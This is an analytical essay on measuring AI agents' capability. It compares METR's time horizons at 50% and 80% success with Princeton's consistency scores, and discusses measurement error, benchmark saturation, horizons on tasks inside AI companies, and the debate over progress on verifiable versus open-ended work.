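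The delay depends more on the doubling time than on the exact ratio. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the delay is about seven months instead of twelve. With the seven-month doubling time Ord used, a tenfold ratio would mean a delay of nearly two years.

Exponential growth also makes the disagreement about 99% horizons less important than it looks. For a given 50% horizon, the constant-hazard curve and the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 17. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length 22 months after the 50% horizon under the constant-hazard curve and 37 months after it under the Weibull curve, a difference of 15 months. These estimates hold only if growth continues at the same pace and the models have no fixed rate of errors on easy tasks.

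### Why METR and Princeton see different trends

METR's 80% horizon uses a stricter success threshold than its 50% horizon, but it still rises whenever a model completes more tasks of a given length, whatever the reason. The Princeton reliability score is meant to exclude the effect of accuracy.

| Agent | Success rate | Meets METR's 80% standard at one hour | Princeton consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
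| Older agent, always solves the same four | 40% | No | 1.00 |
| Newer agent, always solves the same eight | 80% | Yes | 1.00 |
| Newer agent, 80% chance on every task | 80% | Yes | 0.36 |

Both newer agents do much better than the older one by METR's measure, but by Princeton's measure, one is only as consistent as the older agent and the other is much less consistent.

An operator needs both METR's measure and Princeton's. METR's shows how long a task the operator can delegate if it has to be done correctly four times in five. Princeton's covers the remaining failures, including whether they recur on the same tasks, whether the agent's confidence helps predict them, and how much harm they do.

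Some of the contrast arises only because a horizon can double indefinitely, while a score can't rise above 1. Princeton's models span about 26 months, long enough for a horizon that doubled every 131 days to grow 64-fold. On METR's logistic curve, this growth would multiply the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 12 if the slope were 0.6 and by 64 if it were 1. In Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and the most accurate 80%, a 20-fold difference in odds. The tasks differ and the comparison is rough, but the two groups' accuracy results are compatible. The disagreement is about whether the way agents fail has also improved, and METR's horizons provide almost no evidence about that.

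### How far to trust the horizons

METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. It estimated the rest, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November set are estimates too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

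Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the horizons more than how fast they grow. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for the longest tasks would be too short, and it would underestimate the growth.

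The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR said that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that the larger set was an improvement overall. The larger set reduced the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

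Adding tasks has only postponed saturation, the point at which models solve so many tasks that the rest can't be used to measure their capability. By June 2026, METR could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5's time horizon with 38 of its hardest software tasks, because the estimate depends on finding task lengths at which the model often fails. METR has responded by building longer tasks and using other evidence. Its assessment of Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on a competition to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher.

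METR accepts the criticism that its tasks are too clean, which is harder to address by adding more tasks. It replies that time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. On this account, the graph is better at showing the pace of progress than at predicting whether an agent can do a particular job.

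### Horizons on work inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the pace of improvement differs as well. Naam estimated 80% horizons from OpenAI and Google data on tasks inside the companies. Faisal gives these estimates as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for models of the same general capability were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

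The 33-fold gap is less surprising than it sounds. Naam inferred the longer figures from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, rather than METR measuring them. METR's human times come from people new to a project, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors much longer. A gap of this size also falls within the range METR expects between different kinds of work.

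Slower growth at 80% would be more serious, and OpenAI's published success rates give some support for it. For each month, fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates given earlier (for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours) gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

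On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but hardly more dependable on short ones. The October estimate also matches Naam's adjusted figure.

The 80% estimates are fragile, however, because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, and each curve has only two points, so the fit can't be checked. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, almost three times its March value. The kinds of tasks researchers delegated also changed between the two months.

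Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If no one can do 15% of the tasks, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks therefore lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, and they would hold it down even as the agent improved. METR's tasks have far fewer of these problems because METR checks most of them for clear instructions and working scoring. Impossible tasks are a reason to doubt that the low 80% horizon measures only the agent, but an operator who can't tell which tasks are impossible will still experience those failures.

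### A growing divide between verifiable and open-ended work?

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they are right about the chasm, rising time horizons on coding tasks are a poor guide to how soon agents will be dependable at research, management or design.

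Progress may be faster in programming and mathematics because reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark thousands of attempts quickly. That is possible in those fields but not in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that models attempt without outside tools. Recent training has not focused on that setup. But Epoch had only about a year of results on that benchmark from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change.

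METR's judgment tasks and Epoch's tests of its own work show that models are worse at open-ended work, but not that the gap is growing. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, that the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to others. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

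Both sides could be describing the same trend. Suppose a model's horizon is 40 hours on verifiable work and 2.5 hours on open-ended work, and both double every 3.6 months. The gap will grow from 37.5 hours now to about 375 hours in a year, but open-ended work will stay four doublings, or about 14 months, behind. The growing gap in hours matters more for forecasts if the delay in months is growing too.

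There is little evidence on the delay. METR's rating of models at designing evaluations went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, which counts against the idea that open-ended skills have stalled. But one rating on one kind of task can't be converted into a doubling time or compared with the pace in coding. Naam's figures point the other way, but they mix open-ended tasks with routine ones. Matt Putz, a co-author of the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests but said much more work is needed.

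Open-ended work also lacks the automatic tests that let a coding agent keep trying until it succeeds. Someone has to judge each result, and it may take months to discover that a research proposal was bad. Even if models improved equally fast at both kinds of work, they would need a higher success rate on open-ended tasks before people could stop checking the results.
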